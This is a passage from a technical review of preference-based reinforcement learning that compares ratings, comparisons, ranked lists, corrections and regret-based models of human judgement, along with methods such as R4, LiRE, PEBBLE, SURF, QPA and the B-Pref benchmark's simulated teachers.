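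The method sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many segments as the person gave that grade. If she called 30 out of 100 segments bad, the first boundary lies halfway between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. This lets the intervals adapt to harsh and lenient judges. The best number of grades varies. With a simulated teacher, five or six grades beat comparisons on a walking task. On a four-legged robot, two or three grades beat comparisons, and more grades made the results worse. When one of the researchers rated clips of HalfCheetah, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The researchers suspect it is hard to give eight grades distinct meanings and apply them consistently.

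Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss pulls all segments with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's interval, even if the person liked some more than others. This is roughly right except for the lowest and highest grades, whose segments the loss pulls to the ends of the range. The x² terms in the formula cancel, so the probability of the lowest grade keeps rising as x falls to 0, and that of the highest keeps rising as x increases to 1.

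Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the grades. It takes one trajectory from each grade, predicts their returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss is the mean squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its grade. Suppose three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3

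and it falls to zero when the first trajectory's predicted return rises above the third's. Because ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, they give gradient descent nothing to follow. R4 replaces them with soft ranks, which change gradually with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

R4 doesn't need boundaries, and a judge can add or merge grades during training. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, when the ratings contain no errors and the ranks are exact, a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of rated trajectories with different grades. This guarantee is modest because many reward functions can order the rated trajectories correctly and still order new ones differently, and because comparing every pair of trajectories with different grades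 would impose the same conditions.

### R4 in simulation and with people

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated robot tasks against the method of White and colleagues and against PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, which aim to learn more from each comparison. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF learns from unlabelled pairs as well as labelled ones, and QPA selects behaviour close to the current policy for feedback. Simulated teachers gave all the feedback. The table shows the average final return over five runs, measured by the true reward.

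| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest average on five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence for its advantage is weaker than it looks. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's final return was significantly higher than every other method's on four tasks. For walking with the walker, they give a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between R4 and QPA. A difference of 110 can't produce such a small p-value with standard deviations near 200 and only five runs per method, so the test probably counted several episodes from each run as separate samples.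 The p-values for overall learning speed are consistent with five runs. At the researchers' own significance threshold, their tables show that R4 learned significantly faster than all four other methods only on the humanoid, although the text reports three tasks.

One rating and one comparison each count as one answer, so with an equal feedback budget, a teacher who gives comparisons has to view twice as many trajectories. If viewing time is the main constraint, the table understates R4's advantage. But each of R4's answers also contained more information. The simulated teacher sorted segments into 10 to 17 grades without error, using boundaries that the researchers had chosen for each task, while a comparison has only two or three possible answers. A person could hardly apply 17 grades consistently.

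To test the effect of rating errors, the researchers moved some ratings to a neighbouring grade in a pendulum-balancing task. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings moved as the method of White and colleagues did with 10% moved. These errors are mild, since a good run never received the grade of a terrible one.

Eight people then rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They chose how many grades to use, and used between 4 and 12. They often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns, and some grades contained only one clip. With 100 ratings per person, R4 trained the hopping robot to an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for the method of White and colleagues. R4 also did better on the arm. The study supports R4 as a way to learn from human ratings, but it can't show that ratings are better than comparisons, because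 no participant gave comparisons. Seven of the eight participants also had a background in computing, so they weren't typical users.

### Building a ranked list

Ordinary comparisons can also convey how strong a preference is if the learner uses them to build a ranked list. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LiRE, which inserts one new segment at a time by binary search. If the list holds seven segments, ranked from worst to best, the person first compares the new one with the fourth. If she prefers the new one, she compares it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or seventh. If she calls a tie at any point, the new segment joins the other one's group and the search ends.

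Placing the k-th segment in the list takes at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded up. Ranking 100 segments therefore takes at most 573 comparisons, and the finished list gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 ordered pairs if there are no ties. Judging 573 unrelated pairs would give the learner only those 573 pairs, but they could include up to 1,146 different segments. To keep some of that variety, LiRE by default starts a new list after every 100 comparisons. In the simulated tests, a list held about 47 segments in nine groups.

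The learner then trains on every pair in the list with the usual cross-entropy loss. If a person ranks A below B and B below C, the learner also trains on A against C. It can infer that C beats A by more than it beats B, which unrelated pairs wouldn't show. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the returns themselves, which it keeps positive:

P(A) = R̂(A) / (R̂(A) + R̂(B))

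The person never judged most of these pairs. Her answers imply them only if her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that she prefers C to A. If the list has B above C and she compares A with B first, A goes to the top, and the learner records that A beats C. If she compares A with C first, A goes to the bottom, and the learner records that B beats A. Either record is false, and she never makes the comparison that would reveal the error. Choi and colleagues point out that this problem affects other methods too. A method that gives each trajectory a single number also assumes transitive preferences, although with unrelated pairs, the recorded preferences are at least ones the person gave.

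A mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the list holds 63 segments and the new one is worse than all of them. If the person wrongly prefers it to the middle segment and answers correctly from then on, the new segment lands just above the middle, and that one mistake creates 32 false pairs. Such large errors should be rare, and a mistake between two similar segments moves the new one only a little. When Choi and colleagues made a simulated teacher answer up to 30% of questions wrongly, LiRE lost less performance than a method trained on unrelated pairs. They leave consistent circular preferences, which are a different problem from random errors, to future work.

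In simulated tests on recorded data, LiRE beat methods trained on unrelated pairs on most tasks. The researchers also tested it with human judgements on one task, in which a robot arm presses a button from above. One of them gave 200 comparisons for each method. With the standard exponential formula, LiRE succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 38% for unrelated pairs. With LiRE's own formula, the figures were 91% and 43%. The differences are large, but all the judgements came from one person who had helped to develop the method.

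LiRE also has the practical drawback that several people can't work on the same list at once, because each question depends on the previous answer.

### Corrections, demonstrations and descriptions

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of feedback on equal terms in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds in ten environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. They trained expert agents with the true reward and saved copies at various stages of training. They then took 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps for each environment from these copies' runs, and a program generated the feedback.

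Ratings ranged from 1 to 10 according to a segment's return. Comparisons favoured the segment with the higher return and left out pairs with similar returns. For a correction, an expert agent started from the same state as the original segment, and the reward model learned to score the expert's segment higher if it was better. Demonstrations used expert segments without the originals, so the reward model learned to score them above random behaviour.

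The least familiar kind of feedback is a description, such as telling a walking robot that steps with the torso low and tilted are bad. To simulate this, Metz and colleagues sorted individual steps into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions, and gave the learner the average true reward of each cluster. For the sixth kind, descriptive preferences, they told the learner only which of two clusters had the higher average.

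Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results. The order of the other kinds varied with the environment, and demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. Across the environments, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback did as well as the expert, but the swimmer and ant agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

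The success of descriptions isn't surprising, because they bypass the credit assignment problem by giving the learner an almost complete table of the true reward for each step. No person could put values on 10,000 clusters of joint angles and torques, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real descriptions is difficult. Even for the other kinds of feedback, 10,000 answers is far more than the 700 that people gave for each robot task in 2017. The experiment therefore measures how useful each kind of information is when it is plentiful, but not how hard it is to obtain.

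When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions were least affected, while rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. For HalfCheetah, moderate errors sometimes improved the agent's performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that errors mostly affect pairs of similar segments, so the model learns mainly from the clearer differences.

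How closely a learned reward matched the true one also did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. In the humanoid environment, agents came close to the expert even though their learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true reward, while the ant did poorly with a reward that correlated strongly. Kharyal and colleagues similarly report that R4's agent ran better than PEBBLE's in the cheetah environment, even though PEBBLE's reward was much closer to the true reward in how it ranked trajectories.

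Combining the six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, either equally or with more weight on those with lower estimated uncertainty. For HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind, but for the two-legged walker it did no better than the average of the single kinds. Preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six. Simple averaging lets a poor reward model worsen the result of a good one, and the uncertainty estimates may not be reliable enough to prevent this.

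### How far each kind narrows the possible rewards

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how many reward functions remain possible after different kinds of feedback. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the teacher never errs. Each piece of feedback then gives an inequality, w·(Φ(τ⁺) − Φ(τ⁻)) ≥ 0, where w is the list of reward weights, τ⁺ and τ⁻ are the preferred and rejected trajectories, and Φ gives a trajectory's total features. Each inequality rules out some possible weights.

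With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller space of possible reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. A demonstration shows which trajectory is best from a given starting state, but not how to rank the others. A perfect walk, for example, doesn't show whether stumbling is worse than shuffling. Corrections can rank imperfect trajectories, but only those that start in the same state. The advantage of comparisons over corrections therefore comes entirely from pairs with different starting states, where Wirth and colleagues warned that a person may be judging the starting position instead of the behaviour.

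Demonstrations do better when people give only a few answers. Larian and colleagues allowed five answers of each kind in a small grid world, and demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one rules out many alternatives at once, while a comparison, correction or emergency stop supplies a single inequality. With so few answers, it may therefore help to begin with demonstrations, if the person can give them, and continue with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues had done in Atari games.

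How well each kind of feedback works also depends on the questions asked. In a grid world with lava, a robot learned a better reward from emergency stops than from comparisons when the questions were random, because the stops happened just before it entered the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched it. When an algorithm chose both the questions and the grid layouts, every kind of feedback led to almost perfect behaviour in new layouts. But that algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward weights, so the result shows how much good questions could help more than it shows how to find them.

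### What people find easier

The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier than absolute judgements. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that people gave more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them. The clearest contrary evidence comes from White and colleagues, who had 20 people spend 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. Each person taught one of three simulated robots, using clips one to two seconds long.

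In a study by White and colleagues, participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, and felt more successful when they gave ratings. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Yet participants showed no overall preference for either method. One preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

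Participants took longer to answer a comparison than a rating because a comparison involves two clips. Per clip, they were faster when comparing, getting through about 17 clips a minute versus 14 when rating. The ratings in this study also had only two grades, in effect good and bad, which is about the easiest absolute judgement to ask for. In the researchers' own test on HalfCheetah, the agent learned less from ratings with two grades than from ratings with three to seven. The study doesn't show whether people would still find ratings easier with five grades.

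Kharyal and colleagues let people use more grades, and their participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through, so the first three of the eight participants never filled it in. The other five gave only ratings, so their answers don't show whether ratings are easier than comparisons. The low score might mean that ratings are easy, or only that watching short robot clips for an hour is not very taxing.

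These findings don't contradict those of Christiano and colleagues, because feedback that takes little effort can still be inconsistent. A person can call a clip "good" within seconds and still apply a stricter standard an hour later, when the robot has improved. Such changes affect comparisons less because the person judges both clips by the same standard. White and colleagues name fatigue and inconsistent ratings as open problems. Neither they nor Kharyal and colleagues report asking people to judge the same clips again later, which would show how much people's standards had changed.

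## Do people judge behaviour the way the methods assume?

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that a person adds up the reward in each segment and tends to choose the larger sum. This assumption can be wrong even if every judge is careful and consistent. Knox and colleagues believe it is wrong, because the sum ignores where a segment starts and what position it leaves the agent in.

### Regret instead of summed reward

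Their alternative is segment regret. Write V*(s) for the value of state s, meaning the highest return the agent could expect from there. When actions have fixed consequences, the regret of a segment σ with k steps is

regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₖ₋₁ + V*(sₖ))

The bracket adds what the agent collected during the segment to what it could still collect by acting perfectly afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it replaces summed reward with the sign reversed:

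P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

Suppose each step on a grid gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and two segments of two steps start three steps away from it. In segment A, the agent walks towards the goal and stops beside it. In segment B, it walks directly away and ends five steps from the goal. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so under the usual model the person is equally likely to choose either. The starting state has a value of −3, the state beside the goal −1 and the state five steps away −5. The regret of A is therefore −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and that of B is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Under the regret model, the person chooses A 98% of the time.

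The two models can also favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses reward during its clip, so the first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

When outcomes are random, the formula for regret becomes a sum over steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. An action's regret then doesn't depend on whether its outcome was lucky. Buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average has positive regret even if the ticket wins, whereas summed reward is higher for buying the winning ticket than for not buying it.

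The models make identical predictions for two complete runs from the same starting state when no chance is involved. Their predictions differ for segments cut from the middle of runs, and most current methods use such segments.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the right set of best policies, even if the judge never errs. The constant that the standard method leaves undetermined causes no problem here, because any constant that changes which actions are best also changes the segments' regret. But the proof shows only that such answers would be informative, and people may not give them.

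### The delivery experiment

To find out, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. The instructions presented the rewards as dollars. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, and a roadblock cost $1. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

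In most experiments, a person who chooses the segment with the lower true reward may value something that the task's formula omits. Because these participants were all taught the same reward, their answers show more directly how they combined the things that counted towards it.

Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Giving every choice a 50% chance would produce a loss of 0.69. The two models' losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the answer the person gave, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any prediction. In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank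 correlations of at least 0.3.

The researchers then learned rewards from subsets of the answers. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that part, its policies did worse than driving at random.

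The evidence comes from one small map with no randomness. The instructions also told participants to maximise the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged them to think beyond the end of a clip.

### The case for keeping summed reward

Summed reward is much easier to use than regret, because the learner only has to add up the outputs of its reward network. Computing regret requires finding the best possible behaviour under the reward still being learned, and every update to that reward may change which behaviour is best. In principle, the learner has to solve a reinforcement learning problem after each update.

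Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They take a set of policies and calculate in advance how much of each reward feature each policy will accumulate from each state. The value of a policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these totals, and they use the highest value in the set as an estimate of V*. This worked for a reward with six features, but choosing suitable policies would be harder in a complex task. Fitting was also slower than with summed reward, and the loss was unstable. The researchers argue that inverse reinforcement learning began with the same difficulty and has since made great progress. Some later methods avoid the calculation by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons.

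A second objection is that regret measures behaviour against the best alternative, so the judge has to recognise good behaviour. That is hard if she doesn't know how fast a particular robot could run. She may also have an imperfect agent in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences. For example, a short path along a cliff edge may be a good choice only for a skilled robot. In the paper's simulations, it was often better for judges not to assume that the agent would act optimally.

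Not every conflict between people's judgements and summed reward supports the regret model. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips, with each clip's true return shown above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return. The paper attributes this to high-scoring behaviour sometimes looking clumsy or indirect. If people simply dislike clumsiness, a learned reward could penalise it and still be summed as usual.

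### Changing the judge instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to whichever preference model the learner uses. They reused the delivery task and again taught everyone the true reward.

They first showed 39 people the summed reward beside each segment and 43 people the regret, while another 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their answers moved significantly towards the model based on the number they saw, and the learned rewards led to nearly optimal driving more often. This can't be done in practice, because calculating either number requires already knowing the reward.

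Training people is more practical. With practice and corrections, ten participants learned to calculate summed reward and ten learned to calculate regret, and each group's answers moved towards the model it had learned. Training in regret improved the rewards learned from those answers, but training in summed reward made them worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to answers based on summed reward leaving parts of the reward function undetermined. They still conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards.

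In a further experiment, new participants trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship's behaviour in a different grid world with a different reward. Training in summed reward carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. The group trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, so fatigue may explain the failure. Training in regret also had less room to improve judgements, because untrained participants already followed regret more closely than trained participants followed summed reward.

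The easiest intervention was to reword the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers. The researchers then added tunnels with random exits and asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, although the researchers had hoped the change would make people give credit for lucky exits.

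The statistical tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although in most groups all the answers came from only nine or ten people. The p-values therefore overstate how likely the effects are to recur with other people. Still, the wording result matters in practice, because two teams could show people the same clips and collect different preferences by asking different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of question. For a lottery, one answer would show that winning is better than losing, and the other that buying the ticket was a mistake.

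### Letting some moments count for more

Regret changes what people are supposed to add up. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question whether every step counts equally and whether a step can be judged without knowing what came before it. They point to psychological research which found that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. Their model replaces the plain sum with

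score(σ) = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H

and puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward r̂ₜ depends on all steps up to t, and the weight wₜ depends on the entire segment, including what happens later.

The rewards and the weights both come from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Its first part reads the segment in order and summarises the events up to each step. A final layer turns each summary into a reward and two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It compares every query with every key to calculate how much attention each step receives. Averaging this attention over all queries gives the weights, which add up to 1.

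Suppose a four-legged robot walks well for two steps, with rewards of 1 each, and then flips onto its back, with a reward of −4. Equal weights would give a score of about −0.7, while a weight of 0.6 on the flip and 0.2 on each of the other steps would give −2. In the examples Kim and colleagues show, the weights rise sharply when the robot flips over or turns towards its goal.

They tested the model on recorded trajectories, with 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows scores averaged over four tasks in each group. The score is the true reward for mazes and locomotion, and the success rate for robot arms. The second column shows results for the standard reward network, and the third for an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries information from earlier steps but weights all of them equally.

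| Tasks | Standard network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The improvement in the mazes is large and appears in all four tasks. The improvement in hopping and walking comes mostly from a single dataset, where the standard network averaged 11.6 and its results were very erratic. Without that dataset, the averages are 79.4 and 83.5. The improvement for robot arms is small.

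These results don't establish that people give some moments more weight than others when they judge behaviour. The Preference Transformer also did well when a program gave the answers by adding up true rewards, so that neither weights nor history affected them. Kim and colleagues suggest that information about earlier steps helps the network learn a better-shaped reward, which might also explain some of the gains with human answers. The agent trains on r̂ₜ alone, without the weights, and its policy takes only the current state as input, even though the reward depends on earlier states.

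The clearest case for including history is a one-legged robot that learned, from 300 human comparisons, to do a double backflip in each jump. A standard reward network failed to teach this because the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has already turned.

The researchers gave all the answers themselves because they considered crowd workers too unreliable. Even these expert answers often differed from the program's. In the mazes, for example, the program could miss that the robot was heading the wrong way. On some easy tasks, the standard network did worse with human answers than with the program's. A test with a simulated teacher can therefore make a method look better than it would be with people.

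### When judges disagree

Large collections of feedback usually come from several people. A method that pools their answers treats them as if they all came from one person, so contradictory answers may push the reward network's predictions in opposite directions during training.

Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, try to make reward learning more stable when people's answers conflict. Their network maps each state and action to a probability distribution over hidden variables, then converts a sample from it into a reward. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss based on how far the distribution is from a fixed bell curve, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Such penalties normally have a small weight, but the researchers set it to 100. This keeps the predicted rewards within a narrow range and makes them less sensitive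 to conflicting answers.

The method trains several of these networks and averages their rewards, with weights proportional to exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of a network's distribution from the bell curve. A network whose distribution stays close to the bell curve gives little information about that step, so it receives less weight. If three networks have divergences of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The method treats a large divergence as a sign of confidence, but a network with a large divergence can still be wrong.

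Xue and colleagues added their method to PEBBLE and report consistent improvements on walking, running and robot-arm tasks. The answers came from 100 simulated annotators, who differed in how consistently they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they made mistakes and how readily they called a tie. But all of them worked from the same true reward, so the "diverse preferences" of the title are different kinds of error about one correct answer. Real people may disagree about whether a fast, jerky walk is better than a slow, smooth one. Reducing noise won't reveal which of them is right, and averaging their answers may produce a walk that none of them wants. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they pool answers on the convenient but flawed assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined.

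Throwing out the disputed comparisons doesn't seem to help much either. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from a crowd for simulated standing, walking and running. Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the policies, possibly because people agree most on easy pairs, which teach the reward model little. More recent work tries to estimate each judge's reliability, but *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) found that comparisons alone aren't always enough to distinguish reliable judges from ones who answer backwards.

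### How rarely researchers ask people

Answering all these questions requires human data, which is scarce. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than their own authors. Of those that did, 41% included any non-experts, and none described its participants' backgrounds in enough detail. Kharyal and colleagues, who include Muslimani and Taylor, call the gap alarming.

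It would be safer to say that about half of the studies used outside participants. The survey lists 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without, but one reference appears in both groups. The survey leaves out language models, purely theoretical work and papers that appeared only as preprints. It also omits *Preference Transformer*, in which only the authors judged the behaviour. Where the list gives the number of participants, the median is 19.

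The shortage matters because simulated teachers usually choose the segment with the higher summed reward, sometimes with added errors. A method that assumes people judge by summed reward is then tested on answers generated under the same assumption. Metcalf and colleagues nonetheless conclude that simulated answers are a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances, and defend using them to develop methods and compare variants.

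Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment found a similar result on a simple task. Their method first trains the reward model to give random behaviour a low reward. At swinging up a pole on a cart, it performed about as well with 12 human judges, each making 48 comparisons, as with a simulated teacher. It also beat PEBBLE on that task and, with seven judges, on a pendulum task. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups, but they could have missed large differences with groups this small, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI. As in the 2017 experiments, the researchers told people how to judge the clips, in this case by preferring the one in which the pole swung higher.

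## How do later methods need fewer comparisons, and how good are they as baselines?

The 2017 method needed several hundred comparisons to teach a simulated robot and several thousand to teach a game, partly because it trained the agent with policy gradient algorithms. These algorithms are on-policy, so they learn only from the current policy's behaviour and discard that data after each update. This works well when the reward is changing, because the agent never trains on scores from an outdated reward model. But it requires a lot of practice, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that this can place a large burden on the human supervisor.

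### Exploring before the first question

Their method, PEBBLE, starts with a phase in which nobody gives any feedback. Clips of an untrained walker would show little but falls, so during this phase the agent earns a bonus for variety. In state s the bonus is

bonus(s) = ln ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest state among all those the agent has visited. A state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3, so the agent learns to leave familiar postures behind. (PEBBLE also divides the bonus by a running estimate of its spread.) When the teacher sees the first clips, they already show a range of movements.

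After this phase the agent acts on the predicted reward, as in the 2017 method, and stores every step in a large memory called the replay buffer. At regular intervals it stops for a feedback session. The teacher compares pairs of clips drawn from the buffer, and the reward network trains on all the answers so far with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

### Reusing old experience

PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from the behaviour of earlier policies as well as the current one. SAC trains a second network, Q(s, a), to predict the return from taking action a in state s. For each stored step, it moves Q(s, a) towards

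r + γ V(s′)

where r is the stored reward and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, including a small bonus for unpredictable actions. Because each step can serve in many updates, the agent needs less practice.

The difficulty is that r comes from a reward model that keeps changing. Suppose the walker lunged forward early in training and the model gave that step a reward of 0.6. Lunges turn out to lead to falls, and after training on later comparisons, the model gives the same step −0.2. If the buffer still held the old reward, the Q-network would train on 0.6 for old lunges and −0.2 for new ones, and its estimate would settle somewhere in between. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) considers the extra computation this requires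 the method's main limitation, but relabelling takes no extra human time.

### Getting more out of each answer

The replay buffer also contains an almost unlimited number of pairs that nobody has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses them to train PEBBLE's reward model. The model predicts the teacher's answer for an unjudged pair, and if the predicted probability of that answer is above 99% (99.9% on some tasks), SURF treats it as if the teacher had given it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 in predicted return.

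On its own, this would change the network very little, because the size of an update is proportional to 1 − P, which is below 0.01 for such pairs. SURF therefore crops both clips in a pair to the same shorter length, starting at random points, and keeps the answer for the full clips. The network may give that answer a much lower probability for the shorter clips, which would make the update larger. SURF does the same with the pairs that the teacher judged.

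After cropping, the label stays correct only if the teacher would still prefer the same clip when both are slightly shorter or shifted. That's a reasonable assumption for steady walking, but it fails if the teacher preferred a clip because of a recovery in its last few steps and the crop removes them. Training on a confident but wrong prediction is also a risk, because it makes the model more confident in the error.

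In the example Park and colleagues highlight, their method reached a success rate of nearly 100% on a difficult robot-arm task with a few hundred comparisons, while PEBBLE reached about 50%. They averaged five runs, and the teacher made no mistakes.

QPA instead changes which behaviour people are asked to compare. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a comparison can improve the reward model overall but do little for the agent. If a walker has learned to stay upright, comparing two early falls makes the reward model more accurate about behaviour that the policy no longer produces. QPA therefore uses comparisons of what the current policy does. It also trains the agent more on recent experience, where the reward model is most accurate. Hu and colleagues report that QPA needs substantially fewer comparisons and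 less practice. Other teams' results are more mixed. In tests by Kharyal and colleagues, QPA did worse than PEBBLE with the quadruped and the humanoid.

### How B-Pref scores a method

Results like these are hard to compare unless the tasks, the teacher and the number of answers are the same. *B-Pref* set out to provide such a common test in 2021. Its authors are the three who developed PEBBLE and Anca Dragan. For each method and feedback budget, it reports

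score = (average true return after learning from comparisons) / (average true return after learning from the true reward)

If an agent trained on the true reward earns 900 and one trained on comparisons earns 720, the score is 0.8. Fixing the budget matters because almost any method improves with more answers. For robot-arm tasks, the benchmark reports the share of attempts that succeed. It summarises ten runs by their interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters and averages the rest, so one lucky or failed run can't determine the result.

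In the four tasks, a two-legged walker has to walk, a four-legged robot (the quadruped) has to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep an object into a target. The agent receives joint positions and similar readings instead of camera images, so it doesn't have to learn to interpret images. The true reward gives credit at every step, so the agent doesn't have to find a rare reward.

The PEBBLE experiments allowed 500 to 2,000 comparisons for the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm tasks. At the 2017 contractors' speed, one person would need 17 to 28 hours to make 20,000 comparisons, so the arm tasks measure how well a method uses an amount of feedback that few projects have the resources to collect.

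### Six simulated teachers

Earlier tests had mostly used a teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true return. *B-Pref* adds five teachers that each depart from this in one way. For a clip of H steps, its teachers calculate

G = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H

where r₁ to r_H are the true rewards. The teachers choose between two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with G in place of the summed reward and β for consistency, and then reverse the answer with probability ε. The discount here runs backwards, so that a teacher with γ below 1 gives less weight to the start of the clip.

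| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses by chance, with more errors on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Rejects a pair if both clips have a low return |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Calls a tie if the returns are close |
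| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The two thresholds rise as the agent improves. Each equals a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the walker gets a total reward of 600 in a run of 1,000 steps, it averages 30 per 50-step clip, so each threshold is 3. The Equal teacher would then call clips with rewards of 29 and 31 a tie. The Myopic teacher gives the last ten steps of such a clip about two thirds of the weight.

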